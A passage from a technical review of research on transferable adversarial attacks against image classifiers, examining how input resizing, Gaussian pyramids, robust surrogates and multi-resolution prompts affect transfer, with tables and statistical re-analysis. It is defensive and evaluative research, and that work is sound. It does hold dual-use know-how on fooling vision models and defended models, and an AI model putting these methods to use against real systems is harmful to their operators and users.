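*IDATA* (2026) applies this idea to an image generator. The attack works on the generator's latent, a compact grid of numbers from which the generator reconstructs the picture. It splits the latent into a coarse part and three sets of fine detail, then perturbs only the coarse part. This gave a better trade-off between transfer and visibility than perturbing the whole latent, with fewer fine artifacts. The result is only indirect evidence about ordinary perturbations, because the attack has no per-pixel limit and a coarse change to a latent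 can still alter fine detail in the picture.

According to the literature review in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), early studies found that pixel perturbations limited to low frequencies transfer better. Later methods mostly vary or reweight the frequencies during the attack instead of discarding the high ones.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) cites evidence that adversarially trained models are more robust when they process low-frequency information, and infers that high frequencies may matter more for an effective perturbation. This is compatible with the opposite view, that low frequencies matter more, if the best frequencies depend on the target model. A model that shrinks its input can't respond to the finest patterns, but one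 that receives the image at full size may be most vulnerable to them.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) provides evidence that models differ in their sensitivity to frequency. Its attack queries the target directly, so it is not a transfer attack. It builds perturbations from cosine patterns of different frequencies, in proportions that suit many models. Using only the frequency to which ResNet-50 was most sensitive raised success on ResNet-50 by 8.5 points at the smaller query limit, but lowered success on a vision transformer by 21 points. An attack can thus overfit to one model's frequency sensitivity as well as its gradients, and low frequencies are not necessarily the right choice.

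### Surrogates and targets of different sizes

Networks often take different input sizes, so researchers who compare them have to decide how to adapt an image when passing it from one to another. Su and colleagues report that resizing adversarial images can significantly reduce transfer, but they give no figure. They avoided resizing by keeping only the centre of the image when the target's input was smaller than the surrogate's and adding a white border when it was larger. Their success rates for the 306 pairs of networks therefore don't measure the effect of resizing.

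Cropping and padding leave the remaining perturbation intact, but they introduce other errors. Cropping a 299×299 image to fit a 128×128 network keeps only 18% of its area and may cut off most of the object. If the target then makes a mistake, the untargeted success rate counts it as a successful transfer, even if the target would have made the same mistake on a clean crop.

Springer and colleagues instead resized each finished adversarial image to the target's input size by bilinear interpolation. Interpolation takes weighted averages of the pixel changes, so none exceeds the per-pixel budget of 16/255. But shrinking can weaken the perturbation, and enlarging makes its patterns coarser relative to the target's filters. A low transfer score may therefore reflect the resizing as well as the difference between the models. The target's errors on clean images have little effect on their targeted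 tests, because a random mistake rarely produces the class the attacker chose.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by resizing the images to 224×224 before the attack, but one of their targets, Inception-v3, normally takes 299×299 images. Objects are therefore smaller in its input than usual, which may cause errors that the benchmark counts as successful attacks. An evaluator could address this by counting only images that the target classifies correctly when resized the same way but not perturbed.

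The choice matters even more when the surrogates differ in resolution. Suppose an experimenter attacks one surrogate at 112×112 and another at 224×224, then tries both sets of images on targets at 224×224. The first set has to be enlarged, so its perturbations contain no patterns as fine as the finest in the second set. If the first set transfers better, the reason could be its smoother perturbations rather than anything the low-resolution surrogate learned. Limiting the perturbations from the 224×224 surrogate to equally smooth patterns would help distinguish the two explanations.

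## Resizing images during the attack

An attacker can also vary the size of the image while computing the attack. The best-known method, input diversity (DI), randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. DI doesn't change the surrogate, so its success doesn't show that training a surrogate at low resolution, or at several resolutions, would improve transfer. Resizing usually improves transfer when the surrogate had ordinary training, but Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that it makes attacks from adversarially trained surrogates transfer less well.

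### Averaging the gradient over sizes

In Jiang and Chen's main version for ImageNet, the software shrinks the image to a random size between 201 and 224 pixels, places it at a random position in a 224×224 square and fills the rest with zeros. It does this with probability $p$ at each step and otherwise uses the original image. A cat 140 pixels wide might be 126 pixels wide at one step and 135 at the next. The average gradient over $m$ random versions $T_i(x)$ of the image is $\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x J(T_i(x), y)$. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used the same kind of average against a randomized defence.

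Input diversity normally draws only one version per step ($m=1$), but momentum combines the gradients of successive steps, which has a similar effect.

Averaging gradients across image sizes may reduce noise from the surrogate. Suppose the gradient has a part of length 1 that stays the same at every size and a part of length 3 that varies randomly from one size to the next. The cosine between a single gradient and the constant part is 0.32. Averaging 25 gradients reduces the random part to a length of 0.6 and raises the cosine to 0.86. This improves transfer if the constant part reflects features that other models share and the random part reflects details specific to the surrogate, such as how an object lines up with its patch grid.

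Resizing also smooths the gradient. When the software averages 2×2 blocks to halve an image, all four pixels in a block get the same gradient, so the one-pixel checkerboard from the previous section can't arise. Shrinking the image by 10% smooths the gradient less.

The "scale-invariant" attack has a misleading name because it scales pixel values, not image size. It averages the gradient over five copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The copies get darker but stay the same size, so the method provides no evidence about resolution. It can also perform very differently from resizing. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added each method to the same targeted attack. Average success on 14 unseen models rose from 0.8% to 4.4% with scaled pixel values and to 22.4% with input diversity, which resizes the image.

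### Averaging over a Gaussian pyramid

Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, average the gradient over blurred copies. At each step, their attack smooths the image with a 5×5 approximation of a Gaussian. It then makes three smaller copies by dropping every other row, every other column, or both. It smooths the smallest copy and repeats the process, which gives six copies plus the original. Before the surrogate processes them, the software enlarges all six to the original size. The average gradient is

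$$\bar g = \frac{1}{7}\Big(\nabla_x J(x,y) + \sum_{i=2}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\nabla_x J\big(R(x_{i,j}),\,y\big)\Big),$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is copy $j$ at level $i$ of the pyramid and $R$ is the enlargement.

Because of the enlargement, the seven images differ only in how much detail they contain, so the method uses scale space in nearly the strict sense. Input diversity instead changes the apparent size of the object and removes little detail.

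Guo and colleagues computed attacks on four normally trained surrogate models, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. They tested the resulting images on seven defended models. Three were adversarially trained on examples from several networks, and the other defences include an image denoiser and random resizing of the input. The table shows average success rates.

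| Surrogate | Input diversity | Scaled pixel values | Gaussian pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 13.0 | 22.9 | 32.8 |
| Inception v4 | 15.4 | 35.3 | 41.1 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 22.2 | 43.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 27.8 | 32.6 | 47.1 |

The pyramid attack computes seven gradients per step, compared with five for scaling pixel values and one for input diversity, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of blurring from that of averaging more gradients. The pyramid's lead over the best of the five other transformations that Guo and colleagues tried was small, between 1.2 and 7.5 points. Combining the pyramid with input diversity raised the success rate of attacks crafted on Inception v3 to 46.0%, so random resizing and shifting provided some benefit beyond that of the blur.

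In *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhou, Li and colleagues average the gradient over 20 copies of the image, which they shrink by up to 10% and move around the frame. They also flip the copies and blend small versions of the whole image into parts of it, so their method doesn't isolate the effect of scale either.

### Rescaling in targeted attacks

Liu and colleagues' comparison is more informative about scale because they tested basic image transformations one at a time. They computed targeted attacks for 1,000 images on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 900 steps and a budget of 16/255, and tried them on seven convolutional networks and seven vision transformers.

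At each step, the attack had a 90% chance of applying a transformation of random strength. Scaling had the highest average success rate, at 58.0%, followed by shear, which slants the image, at 48.8% and perspective distortion at 48.4%.

Attacks were more successful when they resized the image over a wider range. With its usual narrow range, input diversity had a success rate of 22.4%, and a variant that returns the image to its original size reached 27.3%. Widening the range raised these rates to 36.6% and 41.7%. An attack that both enlarged and shrank the image reached 56.8%.

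S4ST, the finished method, picks a random scale factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7. It shrinks and pads the image for factors below 1, and crops and enlarges it for factors above 1. Scaling alone gave a success rate of 58.2%. Adding random flips and colour changes raised this to 76.8%, and scaling six blocks of the image independently, instead of the whole image, raised it to 83.0%. Scaling was the most useful single transformation, but much of the final success came from the flips, colour changes and independent scaling of blocks.

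Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to features that models share. They represented 1,000 images by their features in each model and counted how many of an image's 100 nearest neighbours two models shared. On clean images, ResNet-50 and the other models shared 42% of neighbours. After a targeted attack without resizing, they shared only 12%, so the attack had changed the surrogate's features in a way that didn't carry over to the other models. Transformations that produced more transferable attacks also preserved more of the overlap.

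Random cropping during training may be one reason scaling works so well. Most vision models learn from crops of widely varying size, so they share some tolerance for changes in scale. Liu and colleagues compared three ResNet-50s: one trained with the usual crops (8% to 100% of the photograph), one with milder crops (41% to 100%) and one without random-size crops. The networks trained with less variation in crop size produced less transferable examples when used as surrogates and were harder to fool when used as targets.

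This experiment changed the surrogate's training but not its input resolution. The network trained without random-size crops was less accurate on ImageNet than the standard one (69.0% against 76.1%), which alone could have made it a worse surrogate. Even with that network, attacks based on scaling transferred better than the others. Liu and colleagues conclude that the variety of object sizes in the photographs themselves matters too.

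Wide scaling is less suitable when objects always appear at about the same size. For a test on aligned face photographs, Liu and colleagues found that models tolerated a narrower range of transformations. They reduced the maximum scale factor to 1.4 and dropped the colour changes, flips and block-by-block scaling.

### Opposite effects on standard and robust surrogates

Guo et al. and Liu et al. used surrogates with ordinary training. Jiang and Chen kept the attack the same and varied the surrogate, comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at a per-pixel budget of 4/255. The attacks were untargeted and took ten steps with momentum, within a budget of 16/255. All four target models had ordinary training, and one of them, Swin-B, is a transformer that computes attention within small windows. The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images, with input diversity off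 or applied at every step.

| Surrogate | Input diversity | Average | Inception v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 44.0 | 51.9 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary | On | 58.6 | 66.5 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 64.6 |
| Adversarially trained | Off | 76.0 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| Adversarially trained | On | 65.7 | 80.9 | 75.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 |

Input diversity raised the average success rate by 14.6 points for the ordinary surrogate and lowered it by 10.3 points for the robust one. As Jiang and Chen increased the probability of resizing from 0 to 1, the two success rates moved steadily in opposite directions. The robust surrogate remained the better of the two even with input diversity on.

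The targets' errors on clean images can't explain these differences, because the images and targets were the same with and without input diversity. When Jiang and Chen counted only images that the target classifies correctly, the changes were larger, at +18.0 and −12.1 points. The 95% interval for the decrease is wide, from 7.2 to 16.9 points, because the size of the decrease varied between targets, but all four targets showed one.

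They also varied the strength of adversarial training while keeping the architecture and training method fixed. The table shows success on 500 images.

| Training budget | Swin-B, off | Swin-B, on | Change | ViT-B, off | ViT-B, on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 | 34.4 | 50.4 | +16.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 | 91.8 | 91.1 | −0.7 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 | 90.0 | 90.1 | +0.1 |
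| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 | 87.8 | 82.1 | −5.7 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 | 78.8 | 71.4 | −7.4 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 | 62.6 | 52.9 | −9.7 |

Input diversity already hurt transfer on Swin-B at the smallest adversarial training budget, but it made no clear difference on ViT-B until the budget reached 2/255. Slight adversarial training improved transfer far more than input diversity did, as expected from the earlier results on slightly robust surrogates. An attacker who has such a surrogate gains nothing from adding input diversity.

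The result held for other kinds of adversarial training. In a further test covering four training recipes and four architectures, input diversity lowered success for all five robust surrogates. The result also held for targeted attacks, although these rarely succeeded. On Swin-B, input diversity raised success from 0.2% to 0.7% for the ordinary surrogate and lowered it from 2.7% to 1.8% for the robust one.

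The size of the effect depends heavily on the implementation. In a second software library, with a different number of steps, step size and preprocessing, input diversity changed attack success on Swin-B by only +0.2 points for the ordinary surrogate and −1.7 for the robust one, compared with +13.2 and −13.1 in the main experiment. Jiang and Chen used the second library to test ten attack methods. Input diversity lowered success from the robust surrogate for all ten methods and raised it from the ordinary one for nine. But most of the individual differences on Swin-B were within sampling error, and the ten results are not independent because the methods were tested on the same images and models.

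### Resizing or shifting

Input diversity both resizes the image and moves it around the frame. To separate these effects, Jiang and Chen ran the attack with neither change, each alone, and both. They used a version that enlarges the image by up to 10%, because a shrunken image can move only within the space freed by shrinking it. The experiment covered six surrogate–target pairs with ordinary surrogates and twelve with robust ones.

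| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Robust | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

The effect of resizing is the average of two differences, one without shifting and one with it. For the robust surrogates this is

$$\frac{(64.0-73.5)+(61.5-71.4)}{2} = -9.7,$$

while the same calculation for shifting gives −2.3. Resizing therefore did about four times as much harm.

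For the ordinary surrogates, shifting the image helped about twice as much as resizing it (8.5 points against 4.4). Much of the benefit that people attribute to input diversity may therefore come from varying the image's position rather than its scale. Liu and colleagues found scaling more useful than any other basic transformation, including shifting, but they used a much wider range of sizes and a harder, targeted task.

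The harm from resizing seems to come partly from smoothing. Bilinear interpolation, the default, lowered the robust surrogate's average success by 10.4 points, while bicubic, which preserves more fine detail, lowered it by 5.1. For the ordinary surrogate, the choice of interpolation changed the gain from resizing by less than two points.

### The bias-variance account

Jiang and Chen explain the opposite effects as a trade-off between bias and variance. Averaging over resized copies removes random variation from the gradient, but resizing also moves the average away from the original gradient. The benefit can outweigh this shift when the gradient is noisy, but a stable gradient has little noise to remove, so resizing mostly hurts.

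They illustrate this with a simplified model. The surrogate's gradient is a fixed signal $\mu$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ input values. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\rho = \|\mu\|_2^2/(d\sigma^2)$. If $\mu$ is also the direction that works on the target, the quality of the attack direction without and with resizing is

$$A_{\text{off}} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{on}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+b/\rho}}.$$

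Here $c$ is the cosine between the signal before and after resizing, so a lower $c$ means more bias. The other constant, $b$, is the share of the noise that remains after averaging, relative to the share of the signal that remains. If $b < c^2 < 1$, resizing helps when

$$\rho < \frac{c^2-b}{1-c^2}$$

and hurts when $\rho$ is larger.

With the invented values $c=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, the dividing line is at $\rho=3.7$. A surrogate with $\rho=1$ improves from 0.71 to 0.86, while one with $\rho=37$ worsens from 0.99 to 0.90. Jiang and Chen measured $\rho$ close to 1 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and close to 37 for the main robust one.

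Measurements of bias and variance on real networks support the idea that ordinary and robust surrogates differ mainly in how much gradient noise there is to remove. The noise was estimated by changing the image randomly by up to 1/255 per value, then compared with the variance of a gradient averaged over 20 resized copies. Averaging reduced the variance for all six ordinary surrogates, to between 4% and 52% of its original level. For eight of the nine robust surrogates, the variance rose because the random resizing added more variation than the averaging removed. The bias, or how far resizing displaced the gradient, was similar in the two groups, averaging 98% of the gradient's length for ordinary surrogates and 85% for robust ones.

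Jiang and Chen present this as a candidate explanation, and their own results give reasons to doubt it. The attack uses one resized copy per step, not 20. The formula treats resizing as a fixed linear operation on the gradient, but on real networks the error in this approximation was larger than the gradient itself. They also estimated the constants for individual surrogates and used them to predict whether input diversity would help, but the predictions were right for only two of seven new surrogates.

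The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 is a counterexample to the explanation that input diversity helps by averaging out gradient noise. Its gradient was very noisy ($\rho=0.4$), and averaging reduced the variance to 3% of its original level, but input diversity lowered success on Swin-B by 6.6 points.

A cruder test was more successful on ImageNet. It measures the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradients at five slightly noisy copies. Before running the attacks, Jiang and Chen recorded their predictions that input diversity would help surrogates that scored below 0.92 and harm those that scored above it. They got the direction right for all seven new surrogates, though one effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The test has limited practical value, however, because an attacker usually knows how the surrogate was trained, and a simple rule based on the training method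 was just as accurate. Each was right in 21 of 27 cases across three datasets.

### Smaller images

The effect was much smaller on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10. When the attack resized the image at half of its steps, four ordinary surrogates gained between 2.1 and 3.9 points, and two robust ones lost 3.6 and 4.3 points. When it resized at every step, an ordinary ResNet-18 gained only 0.5 points.

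On CIFAR-10, shrinking the image by at most one pixel, the smallest possible change, lowered the success of nine robust surrogates against an ordinary target by an average of 7.7 points. Shrinking it by up to 40% lowered their success by 8.1 points, so the range of sizes made little difference for them. Four ordinary surrogates also did worse on average against this target at every range tested, losing 0.5 points at the best range and 6.9 at the widest.

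The predicted pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100. With the usual range of sizes, input diversity changed attack success by −0.1 to +1.5 points across seven surrogates. The largest gain came with an adversarially trained surrogate. The gradient test correctly predicted the direction of the change for only three of the seven.

These results don't show that low resolution makes input diversity less important. Jiang and Chen point out that their datasets also differ in surrogates, targets and transformation. All the CIFAR-100 targets were adversarially trained, which may have hidden the effect of input diversity. On CIFAR-10, input diversity lowered one robust surrogate's success on an ordinary VGG-16 by 6.8 points but made almost no difference on a robust target.

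The perturbation budget also differed, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for ImageNet. When Jiang and Chen reduced the ImageNet budget to 4/255, the robust surrogate's loss shrank from 10.3 points to 2.9, while the ordinary surrogate's gain stayed at 14.6. The smaller budget could account for some of the smaller loss on CIFAR-10. Isolating the effect of resolution would require training the surrogates and targets on the same photographs at several sizes, with the same architectures and perturbation budget.

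### When variety of scale helps

Varying the image size during the attack does not always improve transfer. It helped most when the surrogate had standard training and the attack used a wide range of sizes. On ImageNet, attacks using adversarially trained surrogates generally transferred better without input diversity.

Jiang and Chen did not test S4ST or the Gaussian pyramid, so the same reversal may not apply to either method. But a related result suggests that blurring could be harmful too. When they smoothed a robust surrogate's gradient directly with a small Gaussian kernel, the attack's success rate on Swin-B fell from 67.6% to 49.2%.

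Leaving input diversity on by default when attacking through a robust surrogate also weakens the attack, which makes the model being evaluated look more robust than it is. The same problem may affect comparisons between attacks. Liu and colleagues compared S4ST with a method that uses a slightly robust surrogate, and they ran that method with input diversity on. It averaged 54.6%, against 77.7% for S4ST, and might have done better without the resizing.

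Resizing during the attack can also complicate comparisons of surrogates trained at different resolutions. If training at low resolution makes a surrogate's gradient more or less noisy, input diversity could help one surrogate and hurt another. An experimenter would need to attack every surrogate with and without resizing to separate the effect of training from that of the attack.

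## Adapting the surrogate at low resolution

Input diversity leaves the surrogate unchanged. Naseer and colleagues instead added small parts to a frozen vision transformer, trained them at several image sizes, and attacked the resulting models together. The adversarial examples transferred better than those from an earlier method, and they credit part of the gain to low resolution acting as a regulariser. But the comparison changes several things besides resolution, and in the one experiment that nearly isolates resolution, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical surrogates from scratch at different resolutions and compared how well their adversarial examples transfer.

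### How scale-space prompts work

The method began as a way to fool video models. An image model knows nothing about motion, so Naseer and colleagues gave it extra input tokens, called prompts, that carry information from several frames. For a video of eight frames, the adapted model works as follows:

1. A new self-attention block takes the patch tokens of all eight frames and lets them interact.
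2. The output for each frame is averaged into a single token, which gives eight prompts.
3. The frozen transformer processes these prompts together with a new class token, its original class token and the patches of one randomly chosen frame.
4. A new classifier predicts the action from the average of the processed prompts and the new class token.

Training changes only the self-attention block, the new class token and the new classifier. For DeiT-B, a transformer with 86 million parameters, this means training about 7.7 million parameters. The original class token works as before, and DeiT-B keeps its ImageNet accuracy of about 82%.

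A still image has no frames, so Naseer and colleagues used image size in place of time. They trained the new parts, called scale-space prompts, on ImageNet at 56×56, 96×96, 120×120 and 224×224, which gave several adapted versions of the same frozen network. A 96×96 image has 36 patches instead of the 196 the network was trained on. The smallest model, DeiT-T, classifies 72.2% of ImageNet images correctly at 224×224 but only 7.7% at 96×96. The prompts raised its accuracy at 96×96 to 45%.

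The attack perturbs a 224×224 image and combines the adapted versions in an ensemble. It maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x') - \cos\big(z(x'),\,z(x)\big),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the new classifier assigns to the correct class and $z$ is the original class token after processing. The first term is the usual supervised loss. The second needs no label, and pushes the network's features for the adversarial image $x'$ away from its features for the clean image $x$.

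The paper does not make clear whether the attack shrinks the image before passing it to the versions trained on small images. If it does, the method adds a resizing step to the input diversity that Naseer and colleagues already use. If it doesn't, the versions trained at 56×56 receive images four times as wide as those they were adapted to.

### Transfer to image models

*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) provides the baseline. Its self-ensemble treats one transformer as many classifiers by applying the final classification layer to the class token after every block. An attack then has to fool the intermediate classifiers as well as the last one. The early blocks classify almost nothing correctly this way, so a second version, called token refinement, adds a small module after each block, trained for one epoch on ImageNet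 with the rest of the network frozen. Both versions use 224×224 inputs.

Both papers used the same 5,000 validation images, five from each class, all of which a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer classify correctly. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and all the attacks below used momentum and input diversity. The table gives the fool rate, the percentage of images for which the target's prediction changes. The last column is the average fool rate over all eight targets that the two papers share.

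| Surrogate and attack | BiT-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-L | T2T-24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B, final classifier only | 56.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 69.5 | 63.7 |
| DeiT-B, self-ensemble | 73.0 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| DeiT-B, self-ensemble with refined tokens | 80.1 | 84.9 | 78.9 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| DeiT-B, scale-space prompts | 86.6 | 90.9 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 93.5 |
| DINO, scale-space prompts | 84.4 | 93.7 | 96.5 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
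| CLIP, scale-space prompts | 55.3 | 64.2 | 59.9 | 54.7 | 63.8 |

Scale-space prompts beat the refined self-ensemble on all eight targets. The gain was 6.5 points on BiT-50, a convolutional network, and 16.7 on ViT-L, a large vision transformer. With 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference on BiT-50 is about 0.7 points, so chance can't explain the 6.5-point gain.

CLIP did far worse, although its image encoder has the same architecture as DeiT-B and DINO and received prompts at the same four resolutions. On average, it was no better than DeiT-B without any ensemble. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, and show perturbations that contain what look like fragments of text. They also report that CLIP's text features have an average cosine similarity of 0.31 with its image features for the same class, compared with 0.005 for DeiT-B's image features and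 0.002 for DINO's. I would expect that difference whatever the cause of CLIP's poor results, because CLIP is trained to match images with their captions.

 

CLIP's training aligns image and text features, while DeiT-B and DINO were not trained to match CLIP's text features. The comparison also lacks a version of CLIP or DINO without scale-space prompts, so it can't show whether the prompts helped either model.

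### What else changed

The table shows how much an attacker can gain without changing the resolution. Attacking DeiT-B's intermediate classifiers at 224×224 raised the average fool rate by 18.6 points. Token refinement added 3.9 points, and switching to scale-space prompts added 7.4, but that switch changed at least three things besides resolution.

Attacks crafted on an ensemble of separate models usually transfer better than attacks crafted on a single model, even when every member takes the same image size. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a momentum attack crafted on ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer on 14.5% of images and Swin, another transformer, on 28.1%. When the same attack was crafted on four convolutional networks at once, the rates rose to 32.2% and 65.3%.

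The surrogate also gained new trained parameters, which can affect transfer at the standard resolution. With a plain PGD attack on DeiT-B, adding token refinement to the self-ensemble raised the fool rate on BiT-50 from 23.6% to 37.9%.

The loss was also new, with a term, absent from the self-ensemble, that pushes the features away from those of the clean image. Naseer and colleagues' video experiments provide some evidence that this term matters. When they fine-tuned all of DINO on videos instead of training only the prompts, it became more accurate on videos but a worse surrogate. The accuracy of the video model under attack rose from 45.2% to 56.3% on one dataset and from 7.3% to 13.6% on another. They explain that fine-tuning overwrites the original image features, which makes the feature term less useful.

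The number of attack steps may also have differed. The 2021 attacks used ten steps. The 2023 paper lists twenty for its video attacks and otherwise refers to the earlier settings, so the number for still images is uncertain.

The baseline was also only moderately strong by later standards. Wang and colleagues retested the refined self-ensemble alongside nine other attacks designed for transformers. Five of the nine had a higher average success rate than the self-ensemble when the average excluded the transformer that the nine used as their surrogate. The benchmark does not include scale-space prompts.

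### The resolution ablation

Naseer and colleagues ran their only direct test of adding resolutions on videos. The surrogate was DeiT-B, and the target was TimesFormer, a transformer built for video. The table gives TimesFormer's accuracy on two datasets of human actions, UCF and HMDB, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Attack | UCF | HMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 59.1 |
| DeiT-B without prompts | 75.9 | 28.8 |
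| Eight prompts, 224 only | 55.5 | 12.6 |
| Eight prompts each at 56, 96 and 224 | 53.9 | 11.8 |
| 16 prompts, 224 only | 51.4 | 10.6 |
| 32 prompts, 224 only | 21.5 | 6.5 |

Adding prompts lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on UCF and 16.2 on HMDB. Adding the two lower resolutions lowered it by a further 1.6 and 0.8. Doubling the number of prompts at 224×224 did more than that, and using 32 prompts did far more. (More prompts also means more video frames, so the extra benefit may come from information about motion.)

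Each dataset had about 1,500 test videos. If the two attacks had been tried on separate samples of $n$ videos, the standard error of the difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would be

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

This gives standard errors of 1.8 points for UCF and 1.2 for HMDB, both larger than the measured gains. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.0 to 5.2 points on UCF and from −1.5 to 3.1 on HMDB. Pooling the two datasets, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a gain of 1.0 points with a standard error of 1.0.

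Both attacks probably used the same videos, in which case this calculation may be too pessimistic. What matters then is how many videos changed outcome. Let $b$ be the share that TimesFormer gets right under the 224-only attack but wrong under the multi-resolution attack, and $c$ the share for which the reverse is true. The gain is $b-c$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

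On UCF, a gain of 1.6 points is 24 videos. Naseer and colleagues report only the totals, so the number of videos that changed outcome in each direction is unknown. The standard error would be 0.3 points if 24 videos went from right to wrong and none went the other way, but 1.2 points if 162 went one way and 138 the other. The UCF gain would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if no more than about 10% of the videos changed outcome, and the HMDB gain if no more than about 2.5% did.

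Other work suggests that many outcomes change even between very similar surrogates. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained two VGG-19 networks in the same way on CIFAR-10, from different random starting weights, and found that they agreed on whether an adversarial example would transfer in only about 80% of cases. Two sets of prompts on the same frozen DeiT-B should be more alike than that, but training the prompts again with a different random seed might still shift the accuracy by a point or so. This would be a second source of error, which pairing can't remove and only repeated training runs could measure.

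### From regularisation to transfer

Naseer and colleagues explain why low resolutions should help with an argument in three steps:

1. Training a network at low resolution and then fine-tuning it at high resolution has a regularising effect, as in *DeiT III*.
2. Fitting prompts at low resolution to a network trained at high resolution has a similar effect on adversarial perturbations.
3. The perturbations therefore overfit the surrogate less and transfer better.

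*DeiT III* provides reasonably good evidence of a benefit for a transformer with 632 million parameters trained for 800 epochs. The benefit was within the noise for ViT-B, which is about the same size as DeiT-B.

The argument is weakest where it moves from networks to perturbations. *DeiT III* trains the whole network on small images for 800 epochs and finishes on large ones. Here the order is reversed and the network's own weights are frozen, so low-resolution training can't change them as it does in *DeiT III*.

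The rise from 7.7% to 45% doesn't support this step either. The prompts partly correct the mismatch with the training size, much as retraining the last layers of a ResNet-50 did at 64×64. That improvement at the size the prompts were trained on isn't evidence that the model, or an attack on it, overfits less at 224×224. The low-resolution members of the ensemble can also be weak. The video versions of DeiT-B had an accuracy on UCF of 81.4% at 224×224, 60.0% at 96×96 and 32.3% at 56×56.

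More plausibly, the method regularises a perturbation by requiring it to fool several classifiers at once, so it can't rely on a quirk of any one of them. But this is the usual explanation for why ensembles work, and it doesn't require the classifiers to differ in resolution.

The last step is true almost by definition if "regularised" means that the perturbation overfits the surrogate less. However, regularising the surrogate does not reliably reduce this overfitting. Zhang and colleagues found that mixup and strong weight decay made transfer worse. They also argue that a surrogate trained on ordinary images has gradients closer to those of other models, on average, than one trained on altered images, even when the targets' training data vary. If shrinking counts as an alteration, a surrogate trained on small images would start at a disadvantage. Freezing the network and keeping a 224×224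 member in the ensemble may reduce this disadvantage.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports better transfer from surrogates whose training stopped early, and lists the choice of regularisation as an open question. Later work has answered that question for several regularisers, but not for low resolution.

Low-resolution prompts could also help by making the surrogate slightly robust, an effect separate from reducing overfitting, but nobody has measured this. Robustness is also not a dependable guide to transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy and uses one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. All the correlations between robustness and transfer were between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be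 statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The test also covers only defended models, whereas the large gains from slight robustness were found by comparing defended models with ordinary ones.

### An equal ensemble at 224

The missing control is an ensemble with the same number of members, all trained at 224×224 from different random seeds. It would have the same loss and the same number of trained parameters and attack steps. If it transferred as well as the multi-resolution ensemble, the low resolutions would have contributed nothing.

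A simplified model shows what resolution would have to do to matter. Suppose each member's gradient is the sum of three perpendicular parts: a part of length 1 that the target shares, a part of length $s$ that all members share but the target doesn't, and a part of length $u$ that is unique to the member. If the unique parts are also perpendicular to each other, averaging $K$ members gives a cosine with the useful part of

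$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2+u^2/K}}.$$

Averaging shrinks only the parts unique to each member. With the invented values $s^2=6$ and $u^2=3$, averaging four members raises the cosine from 0.32 to 0.36, and with $s^2=3$ and $u^2=6$, from 0.32 to 0.43. The individual members are equally good in both cases, but the second ensemble is more diverse.

Prompts trained at 224×224 from different seeds all use the same frozen network, so they may share most of their errors, while prompts trained at different resolutions might share fewer. That would be an advantage of using several resolutions, but it would come from diversity rather than low resolution. Testing an ensemble of four sets of prompts all trained at 96×96 would help to separate the two effects.

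Researchers have used controls of this kind elsewhere. In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out that attacks which average over transformed images often use different numbers of copies. They treat the copies as an implicit ensemble and compare methods with the same number of copies, so that no method does better just by computing more gradients. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) builds an ensemble without varying the architecture or the image size. It uses versions of one network saved at different points in training, which reproduce the effect of a more diverse ensemble.

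### Less downsampling inside the surrogate

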